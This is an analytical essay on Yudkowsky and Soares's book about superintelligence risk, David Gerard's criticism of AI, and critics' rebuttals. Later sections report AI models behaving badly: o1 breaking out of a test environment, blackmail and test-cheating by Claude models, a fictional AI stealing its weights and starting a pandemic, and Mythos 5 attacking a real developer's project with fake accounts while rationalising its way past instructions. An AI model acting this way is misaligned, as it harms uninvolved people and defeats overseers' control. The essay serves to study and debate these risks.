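# David Gerard and Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

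## The book, its critic and the limits of this account

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote for general readers about artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses humans at nearly every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill every human being, and that governments should agree to stop anyone from building one. Little, Brown and Company published the book on 16 September 2025, and it entered the *New York Times* bestseller list dated 5 October.

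Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky co-founded it, and a movement known as the rationalist community grew up around his writing and LessWrong, the online forum he started. Soares, MIRI's president, previously worked at Microsoft and Google. For most of its twenty-odd years, MIRI studied alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend. The success of ChatGPT brought existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future) to a wider public. MIRI then shifted much of its effort in 2023 to addressing that public, and the book fits this change.

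David Gerard is an Australian IT systems administrator, born in Perth in 1967 and now living in London, who became known as a critic of cryptocurrency. His *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017) criticizes cryptocurrency's energy use, how often hackers robbed its exchanges, and "smart contracts", programs that run on a blockchain and that Gerard considers neither smart nor legally contracts. *Libra Shrugged* (2020) covers Facebook's planned currency, Libra, and how central banks reacted to it. Gerard has also edited Wikipedia since its early days. He was an administrator there until July 2025, when he resigned after other editors opened a recall petition against him.

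Gerard's current project is Pivot to AI, a newsletter, video series and podcast that criticises the AI industry. Its slogan, "It can't be that stupid, you must be prompting it wrong", mocks the industry's defenders. A photo caption on the page for Stilgherrian's February 2026 podcast episode, *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard*, describes Gerard as waiting patiently for the AI bubble to burst. "AI bubble" refers to investment in AI far beyond what its returns can justify.

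Gerard covered the book and its press tour in Pivot to AI. This account does not report his specific arguments about the book because that coverage was not available. It relies on what Gerard has written and said about AI elsewhere, on Yudkowsky and Soares's statements of their case, and on other critics and researchers, who are named where their arguments appear. Gerard may or may not share the critics' and researchers' objections.

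### The thesis and its conditions

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if any company or group, anywhere, builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, then everyone on Earth will die. The claim is not about the chatbots of 2025, and it contains no date. Soares told Spencer Greenberg (2025), in the podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, that he could tell stories in which less than two years remained and others in which twelve did. The claim also does not extend to an AI built on a better understood basis. Soares sees nothing in principle that prevents humanity from making an AI that does good, but he doubts that more training of the present kind will produce one.

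Yudkowsky and Soares do not qualify the sentence in the book with "probably". Soares was slightly more cautious in his interview with Yascha Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, where he called universal death the "most likely outcome". MIRI says its research leadership would put the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term. Soares complained to Greenberg that people often mistake the argument for one about a tiny risk that deserves attention because so much is at stake. He and Yudkowsky mean that extinction is what happens by default, and that people can still avoid it by not building the machine.

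### Grown, not designed

The argument begins with how developers make AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and when it misbehaves they can usually trace the fault to something they wrote. A modern AI model starts as billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that an automatic procedure compares each output with the training data and adjusts every weight slightly, according to whether it made the right answer more or less probable. After billions of repetitions, the outputs become intelligent. Further rounds of training reward answers that people rate highly and chains of written reasoning that end in correct solutions.

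Developers understand the training procedure but not the models it produces. AI Frontiers compares them to someone who gives a plant water, soil and sunlight but knows nothing about photosynthesis. Soares gives examples of companies trying to correct finished models. When ChatGPT flattered its users too much, OpenAI added a standing instruction to stop, which he says largely failed. When Elon Musk wanted the chatbot Grok to be less "woke", some retraining led it to call itself MechaHitler. Such cases are good evidence that developers lack fine control, but they do not show how a far more capable system would go wrong, or that the result would be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares need further arguments for those claims.

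### Goals nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for difficult tasks produces systems that act as if they want things. This matters because a system that nobody designed in detail might still be harmless if it did nothing on its own initiative. Soares means this as a claim about behaviour, not feelings. A strong chess program defends its queen whether or not anything inside it cares about the queen, and a program that threw its queen away would not win reliably. He says an AI able to run a company or complete a long research project will likewise gather resources and work around obstacles, including an operator trying to switch it off, because long tasks require it.

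His main example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 on a hacking exercise called capture the flag, in which the player has to steal files from several servers. The testers had forgotten to start one server, which made the task impossible as set. The model got out of the test environment, started the server itself and added a command that made it output the file. According to Soares, OpenAI had trained the model mostly on mathematical puzzles, not on hacking.

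Mounk objected that this looks like a machine doing its assigned job in an unexpected way, which is worrying but familiar because people gave an instruction and left a loophole. The objection is fair in the case of o1. Soares replied that the case supports only half of his argument. It illustrates persistence, but the claim that AIs will persist toward the wrong things needs other support.

Those grounds are chiefly an analogy with evolution. In this analogy, natural selection is a training process whose single target was passing on genes. It gave early humans simpler desires that went along with the target at the time, among them a taste for sugar, salt and fat, rather than a wish to pass on their genes. People who followed that taste when food was scarce ate well and left more children, so an observer would have thought them well fitted to the target. Once their descendants had technology,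 they made ice cream and sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value. They also invented birth control, which works directly against the target. Their tastes had stayed much the same, but they had far more ways to satisfy them.

For an AI, the counterpart of reproduction is whatever its developers reward, such as user approval. The model may learn to be helpful, or it may learn something that coincides with helpfulness only while the model is weak. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical system that gains power and finds that drugging people is the best way to make them express happiness. Soares suggested to Mounk that an AI might come to prefer farms of puppets, something like lobotomised humans, to the people it was meant to serve. Neither example is a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could name the final preference in advance, just as nobody studying people on the savannah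 could have predicted ice cream.

The analogy also affects what counts as evidence. Greenberg suggested that the GPT models had become better behaved with each generation, which ought to be encouraging. Soares answered by comparing two theories of early humans, one that they cared about reproduction and the other that they cared about things that happened to go with it. Both theories predict that cleverer humans would have more children, so their reproductive success cannot show which theory is right. He argued that good behaviour in training is uninformative for the same reason, and that one has to look at the odd cases. He cited chatbots that told users in a psychotic state that they were the chosen one, even though the same chatbots, when asked, would say that such a person should get some sleep.

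This reasoning is consistent, but if ordinary good conduct can never count against the thesis, the thesis is hard to test before the event. Any assessment of it then depends heavily on how one interprets a small number of failures.

Mounk also objected that humans are badly misaligned by evolution's standard, yet the species is thriving. Soares replied that much of what people value, from family life to an elaborate dinner, is also a departure from maximum reproduction, and people are content with it. An AI could be just as content with its own departures from what its makers wanted. Humanity is in evolution's position in this analogy, so an AI doing well would be no comfort to humans. Soares grants that natural selection differs from gradient descent, the method that adjusts an AI's weights, though both improve a system by many small steps.

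### Why humans would lose

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would kill people as a side effect of its building work, not out of malice. Strange goals would not make it deadly on their own, but an AI pursuing almost any goal could get further with more energy and more computers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's position to that of orangutans. Most people wish orangutans well, but people destroy their forests anyway because they want the land. Soares does not think a little concern for humans would help much, because people had some fondness for wolves and bred them into dogs.

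Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls" when predicting the outcome of a conflict. Predicting which moves the chess program Stockfish will play against a human is a hard call, but predicting that it will win is an easy one. They think the same is true of a conflict with a superintelligence. In their view, running on a server would not confine it, since it could pay, persuade or blackmail people into acting for it. They give the example of @Truth_Terminal, an AI with an account on X that asked its audience for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. The middle part of the book tells a story of one such takeover. AI Frontiers notes that the AI in the story need be no more than a "moderately genius human", because it can copy itself almost instantly, think faster than people and work without rest. The argument also doesn't require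 an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself to become more intelligent. Soares considers that possible, but he told Greenberg it was "not central at all".

The argument depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. Soares defined it for Mounk as an AI better than the best human at every mental task. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, defines it as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The treaty's definition already assumes that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, so the remaining dispute is over whether anyone could build one and what it would do. If Yudkowsky and Soares use Soares's definition, they still have to show that mental superiority is enough to win. Chess offers only partial support for that, since its rules are fixed and both sides start with equal forces.

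### One try, then a treaty

People usually master a dangerous technology by failing at it first. Soares's examples include alchemists who poisoned themselves with mercury and rocket builders who died in their own explosions. He argues that a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it. The online essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* makes the point with space probes, which engineers cannot reach to repair after launch. It ridicules the idea that an antenna for software updates would solve the problem.

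The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom a commenter quotes in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, thinks that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that researchers can learn nothing from experiments before that try. Christiano rejects the second claim because he expects researchers to learn a lot by trial and error on earlier systems. The disagreement depends on how well lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. Someone convinced by the evolution analogy will expect them to carry over badly, because the trouble appears only once the system has new options.

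Mounk asked why people could not switch the machines off when the danger became visible. Soares thinks they still could, but he worries that companies treat the warning signs as quirks of immature products and carry on developing them. He also worries that an AI with dangerous aims would have reason to hide those aims until nobody could stop it. He would expect havoc once an AI surpassed the best humans at everything, thought a thousand times faster and was running on computers nobody knew about.

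Yudkowsky and Soares therefore ask states for a ban. Their draft treaty prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of a computer, and requires advance notice of runs down to a hundredth of that size. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared facility monitored by a new International Superintelligence Agency. They say that they are not policymakers and that many of the numbers are guesses. They are more certain that a non-signatory that created even one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, and that other states should treat it accordingly.

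MIRI's governance researchers revised the plan two months after the book appeared. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances until AI development can go ahead without the risk of catastrophe. It relies less on a central agency and leaves most of the checking to the leading members, above all the United States and China, which already have intelligence services able to do it. MIRI was still promoting the proposal in May 2026, when it published a *Summary* (2026) for readers unlikely to finish the full text, which runs to more than fifty pages.

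## What Gerard has said about AI in other writing and interviews

Gerard came to Yudkowsky and MIRI through cryptocurrency, and wrote about them more than two years before the book appeared. *Ineffective altruism* (Gerard, 2023), published in February 2023, a few months after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, examined effective altruism, a movement that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had supported. The movement tries to measure charity so that each donation does the most good. Gerard argued that the rationalists had more or less taken it over, bringing the belief that a rogue superintelligence is the greatest threat to humanity. He called Yudkowsky an "influential Artificial Intelligence crank" and thought that MIRI's mathematicians did very little.

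Gerard explained that the subject belonged on a cryptocurrency blog because the two groups overlapped. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had been MIRI's largest individual donor in recent years. Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, who helped run his businesses, took part in the rationalist subculture. Gerard was kinder to the movement's ordinary members, many of whom he thought were sincere and hard-working. He described FTX's dealings with them as affinity fraud, in which a swindler wins people's trust by posing as one of them.

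Gerard also said that he had written most of the article on Roko's basilisk at RationalWiki, a site that mocks pseudoscience. Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment, first posted on LessWrong, about a future AI that tortures simulations of people who did too little to help create it. Gerard uses it to show how many odd beliefs a person must hold before rationalist ideas make sense. This criticism of the community has some merit, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about superintelligence does not rely on the basilisk.

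### "The same grift"

Gerard's fullest statement on AI from this period is *Crypto collapse? Get in loser, we're pivoting to AI*, an essay of 3 June 2023 that he wrote with Amy Castor, his partner on a cryptocurrency newsletter. Castor and Gerard (2023) called AI "the same grift. And frequently the same grifters." Gerard explained why they had turned to AI in a comment under *The AI hype machine might be in trouble* (2023), a post on Freethought Blogs. He said that half the crypto blogs were making unconvincing moves into AI, so trying it themselves seemed fun, and that it was also a chance to "get stuck into the LessWrong rationalists".

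The evidence given for "the same grifters" is a list of investors and companies. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which had published and then deleted a glowing profile of Bankman-Fried, had "gone full AI". The cryptocurrency investor Paradigm had widened its focus to include AI. IBM had earlier moved its failed blockchain unit into the unit for its failed Watson AI, and was now promoting blockchain and AI together.

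Castor and Gerard also think AI is sold the way blockchain was. They say "artificial intelligence" has never named any particular technology. Since the 1950s people have applied the term to expert systems, Siri, Google Translate and much else, which have little in common except the marketing. They compare it to "Web3", the label investors used to sell blockchain products. They also cite Anil Dash's observation that venture capitalists are reusing the strategy of Uber and Airbnb, which was to break the law as hard as possible and then build new laws around the business.

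Castor and Gerard describe ChatGPT as "a stupendously scaled-up autocomplete". It produces text that is statistically likely to follow the text before it, and it has no concept of truth or falsity. They point out that it arrives at its correct answers in the same way as the errors people call "hallucinations". They attribute the public's excitement to the ELIZA effect, named after a 1966 chatbot. Its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed at how readily normal people took a simple program for a mind.

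Castor and Gerard's examples are mostly of people trusting AI too much. A professor at Texas A&M asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays, and gave the students zero after it replied that it might have. Two experienced lawyers filed a brief with precedents that ChatGPT had made up. The National Eating Disorders Association replaced its hotline workers with a chatbot four days after they unionised, and withdrew it when it gave callers damaging advice. They conclude that investors want AI mainly as a way of "treating workers badly".

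They concede that the technology "is interesting and does things" and that the code GitHub's Copilot writes "frequently works", although they say it also reproduces other people's copyrighted code and introduces security holes. One reader commented below the essay that the comparison with blockchain was unfair, because he used deep learning in his job and it worked. One of the two authors seems to have agreed that some of it works, adding that it would be nice if people called it something other than "AI".

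### What the essay says of Yudkowsky and AI doom

Castor and Gerard say that present technology is "not within a million miles of" an AI takeover, though they do not say that one is impossible. They also say that the takeover scenarios come from science fiction, going back to the 1920 play *Rossum's Universal Robots* and arguably to *Frankenstein*. Where an idea comes from is weak evidence about whether it is true, so their argument depends mainly on the claim about present technology.

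They say Yudkowsky has no qualifications or experience beyond raising money for MIRI and finishing a popular Harry Potter fan novel. They criticise his March 2023 article in *Time*, which they say suggested air strikes on foreign data centres running unregulated AI. But they stress that he is not a charlatan and means every word, which they think may be scarier.

The essay's main case study is a news story from two days earlier. A US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, told a conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its human operator for getting in the way. The press ran the story widely, and Yudkowsky reacted as though his warning had come true. The Air Force then denied that any such simulation had taken place, and the conference's organisers explained that Hamilton had described a thought experiment. Castor and Gerard were right that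 reporters had presented fiction as fact. Their other objection, "Why would you program your AI that way in the first place?", is weaker, because Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such behaviour emerges from training without anyone programming it.

Castor and Gerard treat Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, differently from how they treat Yudkowsky. Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could threaten humanity's existence and asked the government to license large providers such as OpenAI. At about the same time, he told the European Union that OpenAI might leave if he disliked its regulations. Castor and Gerard infer that he wanted "a regulatory moat" and note that nobody took him at his word and shut OpenAI down. They are equally suspicious of the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which Altman promoted. The Center for AI Safety, which published it, got about 90% of its money from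 Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had also founded a company in which Altman was a large investor.

This is an early form of the hype thesis, the claim that warnings of all-powerful AI help AI companies by advertising their products' power. The thesis offers a plausible motive for Altman's warnings but fits Yudkowsky badly, since he wants governments to stop companies like OpenAI, and Castor and Gerard themselves regard him as sincere.

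### Later posts and interviews

A September 2023 post on Gerard's blog had the summary line "The LLM is for spam". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In April 2024 he wrote about Vortax, a fake AI company, and likened it to the days of initial coin offerings, when start-ups sold newly invented tokens to the public. He wrote that there was now money "in creating companies that don't exist".

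Gerard's interviews are harder to use because the published notes are in his hosts' words. Stilgherrian titled the 5 October 2024 episode *The 9pm AI Just Doesn't Work with David Gerard (#NotAllAI)*, conceding in the hashtag that some AI does work. The two discussed why, as Stilgherrian put it, "the much-promoted AI utopia won't happen", and placed the idea of a robot uprising in its cultural context. On 13 February 2026 they talked about the AI economy, chatbots left to run a business, the addictive nature of chatbots and Elon Musk's plans for data centres in space. Stilgherrian told the industry's "bros" that "we do not believe your claims", evidently including Gerard in the "we".

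Gerard also appeared on *Stupid Sexy Privacy*, a podcast written by the privacy specialist B.J. Mendelson. According to the undated episode notes, he explains how the AI bubble, like crypto, is a scam funded by venture capitalists. "Scam" is the show's word, although it is close to the "grift" of 2023. The financial adviser Phil Ferguson also interviewed Gerard in May 2025. Gerard's only comment on that interview was that half of it was about AI and that it "came out very well". The notes show that he was still discussing AI as a bubble in 2026, but they include little of his reasoning, which the 2023 essay explains better.

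### What the comparison with cryptocurrency can show

If the investors who overpaid for cryptocurrency are now buying AI companies and selling them to the public with the same promises, that is a reason to suspect that AI companies are overpriced. Many people who don't object to the technology suspect this too. In *AI's double bubble trouble*, a *Financial Times* column, Thornhill (2025) listed the International Monetary Fund, the Bank of England and Goldman Sachs among the institutions whose analysts had warned of valuations unseen since the dotcom crash. A year later the Bank of England was more worried, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026).

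None of this shows what the technology can do. Thornhill wrote that technology investors answered the warnings by distinguishing a "good" industrial bubble from a "bad" speculative one. An industrial bubble is supposed to leave useful things behind even when the investors lose their money. Those investors have an obvious interest in saying so, and Thornhill thought that AI was probably both. But the distinction is real, and it is where the analogy with cryptocurrency fails. Most buyers wanted a token because they expected to resell it at a higher price, so a fall in the price removed most of its appeal, whereas a program that writes working code would still do so after its maker's shares had collapsed.

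A crash could still matter to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because training the largest models is very expensive. If investors stopped funding it, progress would probably slow. That would give governments more time, but it would not make a superintelligence safe if someone built one later.

### Capability in 2023 and in late 2026

Gerard's argument therefore depends on his separate claims about what AI can do. In June 2023 he and Castor wrote that ChatGPT "certainly can't replace human thinking", that systems sold as AI were "still at the extremely unreliable chatbot level", and that there was no reason to expect more data to make an autocomplete think like a person. Much of this was a fair description of the products available that month, but it was a poor guide to later ones.

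In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the programmer Jarred Sumner (July 2026) described moving his software project, about 535,000 lines of code, to another programming language. The move took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude.

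Gerard could reply that neither case shows a machine thinking as a person does, and that developers achieved these results by more than adding data. Both points are reasonable. Since 2023 developers have relied heavily on training that rewards correct solutions, so his narrow claim about data may be right. But "autocomplete" describes how a model produces its output, one piece at a time, and that doesn't clearly limit how good the output can be. The book's argument also doesn't depend on an AI that thinks like a person.

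His complaint about reliability has held up better. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) that when testers asked seven chatbots about voting logistics in October 2026, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date. Lawyers and voters still have reason to check a chatbot's answers, even if a related model can do original mathematics.

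Gerard's writing from 2023 suggests he would doubt the premise that anyone can build a superintelligence with something like present techniques, though he did not say this about the book. Someone who shares his view could accept all of Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning about what a superintelligence would do and still see no need for a treaty against a machine that nobody is close to making. The results of 2026 make "not within a million miles" much harder to defend than it was in 2023, but they do not refute his position. An AI that surpasses people at some hard tasks still does not surpass them at nearly all, and how fast the remaining gap will close is disputed.

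### The dispute over his Wikipedia editing

Rationalists have a long-standing complaint about Gerard that is unrelated to AI capability. In 2024 a writer using the name tracingwoodgrains published a very long profile accusing him of using Wikipedia to damage the rationalists' reputation. The writer openly takes a side, identifying as "a close onlooker" with strong opinions who values the communities Gerard attacks.

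According to the profile, Gerard joined LessWrong in 2010, posted more than three thousand comments and got on well with its members for several years. He soured on the site around 2013 and 2014. He disliked its tolerance for talk of race and IQ, and had come to associate it with neoreaction, a far-right internet movement that wants a return to hierarchy and one-man rule. He then became the most frequent editor of Wikipedia's article on LessWrong. tracingwoodgrains says he used that position to play up neoreaction and Roko's basilisk and to remove favourable material, although a survey of the site's members had found that fewer than 2% called themselves neoreactionaries.

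The most specific charge is that Gerard partly cited himself on Wikipedia. According to this account, he spent months helping his friend Elizabeth Sandifer research and edit a book on neoreaction, which cites the RationalWiki article on the basilisk. When an acquaintance of theirs wrote an essay about the book, Gerard cited the essay on Wikipedia as a source for the link between LessWrong and neoreaction.

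Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular rationalist blogger, did not want *The New York Times* to print his real name. Gerard gave the paper's reporter a large amount of material. During the same period he edited Alexander's Wikipedia article and repeatedly restored an academic paper that Alexander had published under his real name. After the *Times* article came out in February 2021, Wikipedia's editors voted to ban Gerard from editing about Alexander.

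During that dispute Gerard denied having a conflict of interest and asked his accusers to show one from his edits. He declined to talk to tracingwoodgrains for the profile, saying he could not see it as "any sort of productive use of my time". One reader defended part of Gerard's case, arguing that the profile understates the ties between LessWrong and neoreaction and pointing to recent social events where the two groups had mixed. The edits and the ban are on the public record, but the profile's explanation of Gerard's motives as the bitterness of a spurned lover is tracingwoodgrains's own interpretation.

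The episode affects how far readers should trust Gerard's descriptions of rationalists. Someone who has feuded with a group for years may know it well but leave out facts in its favour, so his accounts of Yudkowsky's career and MIRI's work need checking against other sources. The episode doesn't affect whether chatbots make things up or AI shares are overpriced, since anyone can examine the evidence for those claims. Yudkowsky's argument should likewise be judged on its merits. His lack of formal qualifications, which Castor and Gerard stress, may be a reason to check his technical claims carefully, but it doesn't refute his argument.

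## The book's premises tested by argument and by observed AI behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion depends on three premises. The first is that people can build a superintelligence, and soon enough that a treaty makes sense now. The second is that training will give it goals that conflict with human survival. The third is that it will win the conflict. Critics dispute all three. In 2026, several AI models attacked real computer systems during tests, which provides some evidence on the second premise and a little on the third.

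### Building a superintelligence

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and security site Lawfare, Jakub Kraus (2025) lists the book's fairly general reasons for expecting a superintelligence. Company executives are openly planning to build one and stand to profit from it. Companies could use AI to automate AI research, which would speed up AI development. No law of physics prevents silicon minds from surpassing biological ones, and people once thought aeroplanes and rockets were unattainable too.

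The argument from physics shows that a superintelligence is possible, but not that it is near. Executives' plans are also weak evidence that it is near, because executives use these plans to raise money.

Clara Collier complained in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review for the magazine *Asterisk*, that the book spends whole chapters on the motives of future AIs and very little space on how they would come to exist. Collier, a rationalist who worries about superintelligent AI herself, objects mainly to the treatment of "fast takeoff", the idea that AI will go rapidly from subhuman to superhuman at most or all intellectual tasks. She says the book gives this idea two sentences in the introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AIs would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier points out that they have spent plenty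 of time there.

Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, and Soares similarly told Greenberg that self-improvement was not central. Collier disagrees with Yudkowsky, and each is partly right. A superintelligence could arrive gradually, so the first premise does not require a sudden jump. The claim that humanity gets only one try, which is part of the dispute about goals, does require something closer to one.

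Defenders of the book can also argue that, because its title begins with "if", Yudkowsky and Soares only have to describe what would happen once somebody built a superintelligence, not explain how to build one. This is a fair defence of the thesis, but it does not help much with the treaty, because worldwide limits on computing would be hard to justify if a superintelligence were a century away. The mathematical results of 2026 have weakened another possible objection, that present models only find and reproduce correlations in data and that nobody has shown this to be a route to original thought.

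### Goals that conflict with ours

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the most hostile case against the second premise. They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts about the weaker systems that already exist, and argue that if it predicts nothing about them, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce an unfriendly superintelligence.

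Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing systems. Their online supplement lists six kinds of case that they think reveal "alien drives", including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and cheating on coding tasks by the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail and cheat, that Hitler, whose name Grok adopted, was human, and that such behaviour is rare. Collier similarly argues that flattery by AI is not mysterious, because it arises from the fact that it keeps users engaged and makes the product more profitable.

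One reader commenting on the Mechanize essay thought this dispute about alien motives was a distraction. The reader argued that any human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, because that person would have preferences other people do not share. This is a good defence of the book's conclusion, but making it means giving up the book's own explanation of where the danger comes from.

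Barnett and colleagues also reject Soares's view that good behaviour in training is uninformative. They say that by the same reasoning, one could suspect a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of plotting to poison everyone, which nobody would do without specific evidence. Another commenter defended the book by arguing that some dangerous behaviours may not appear until a system is very capable, so an argument for expecting them has to be logical rather than empirical.

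The cookie example is weaker than it looks, since people have long experience with colleagues and very little with AI models. But the commenter's defence shows only that hidden danger is possible, which is not enough to support Yudkowsky and Soares's view that extinction is close to certain.

Barnett and colleagues then attack the analogy with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little of the information in a brain and nothing that the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly, which they think makes it more like a person's upbringing. Someone raised where everybody considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably think so too. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, check its progress and introduce clever tests.

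Soares concedes that the two processes differ, but that does not answer this point about precision. Yudkowsky and Soares's point that different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training is a better answer, because fine control over a network's numbers is not the same as control over which of those goals it ends up with. A child also starts with a brain that resembles its parents' brains, whereas a model starts from random numbers, though it learns from an enormous amount of human writing.

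Even if training goes wrong at first, developers might correct it as they go. Barnett and colleagues say that cars and planes became safer this way, and that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw problems and patched them. They expect a long period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over the world. They say Microsoft is in that position now, since nobody could easily switch it off and it could not easily conquer anyone.

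Yudkowsky and Soares reply that slow progress would not help. They compare AI to unfriendly dragons, which would roast the people who enslaved them once they matured, however slowly they grew up. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. Yudkowsky and Soares's more serious reply is that, as with space probes, tests on safe systems cannot guarantee how a dangerous one will behave. Kraus doesn't see why the division between safe and dangerous systems should be so sharp.

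Kraus's main reason for optimism is that people could use AI to speed up alignment research. The book answers that an AI able to find useful techniques by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. The supplement goes further and says that humans cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds this bold, and thinks it is hard to rule out a system clever enough to have useful ideas and still safe enough to work with.

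Collier's most damaging criticism is that Yudkowsky has kept his conclusion while changing his argument for it. The book treats the way developers grow AIs as a reason to expect strange values, but Yudkowsky already expected such values by 2006, when he thought programmers would write an AI by hand and its values would change as it rapidly improved itself. Collier calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". She expects Yudkowsky and Soares to reply that the dynamics of superintelligence do not depend on how it is built, but she then wonders why the book spends so long on how companies build AI today. The change of argument does not make the conclusion false, but it does suggest that the facts about modern training contribute less to Yudkowsky's confidence than a new reader would suppose.

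### Who would win

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus objects that "intelligence is not the same as power". In the book's takeover story, an AI named Sable steals its own weights, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Each step works partly because people are careless. Sable's makers ignore that it has started to think in a language they cannot read, and neither they nor the laboratories have adequate security. Kraus suggests that developers could also have cheap, fast AI models read everything a stronger model writes and look for signs of malice.

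He also doubts that thought alone can produce new weapons quickly, because research needs experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would rely on simulations, extract more from existing data and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could save a lot of time, but still thinks that inventing microscopic self-replicating factories, as Sable does, might be hard for an AI only moderately cleverer than people.

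Readers of the newsletter Understanding AI debated a more basic limit, chaos. One pointed out that in chaotic systems such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow until prediction fails, and no amount of intelligence removes those errors. Others replied that an AI would only need to be much better than its opponents, not to have perfect foresight. One quoted an argument that a fast controller can manage an unstable system it cannot predict for long, such as the hot plasma in a fusion reactor. Chaos therefore limits long-range plans more than it limits an AI that can keep adjusting.

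A superintelligence might face billions of other capable AIs as well as billions of people. Yudkowsky and Soares think those AIs would side with each other, since nobody would know how to keep them loyal to humans. Kraus replies that alignment may be easier than they think and would not have to be perfect to prevent collusion on that scale. On this point the third premise depends on the second, because an AI that goes wrong will have strong opponents if developers can align most of the others fairly well.

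The last question Kraus calls unsettled is what the world will do before a superintelligence exists. In the book's scenario, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem still open when the book appeared, yet its makers do no real safety testing and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus finds this implausible because he expects visible disruptions to alarm the public and lead to regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says it would take another book to assess that claim.

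### The attack on a software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, had one such shock in July 2026 while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag exercise broadly similar to the one OpenAI had given o1. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

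In its written reasoning, the model described its targets as "personas" in the exercise. If it had good grounds for that, the test's design was mainly at fault. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, adding facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

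After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it returned to the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing one. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

Its reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional were also poor. For example, it often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a machine, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument and found that all of them favoured carrying on. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability does not explain the pattern. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning"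 and think the most likely motive was to finish the task.

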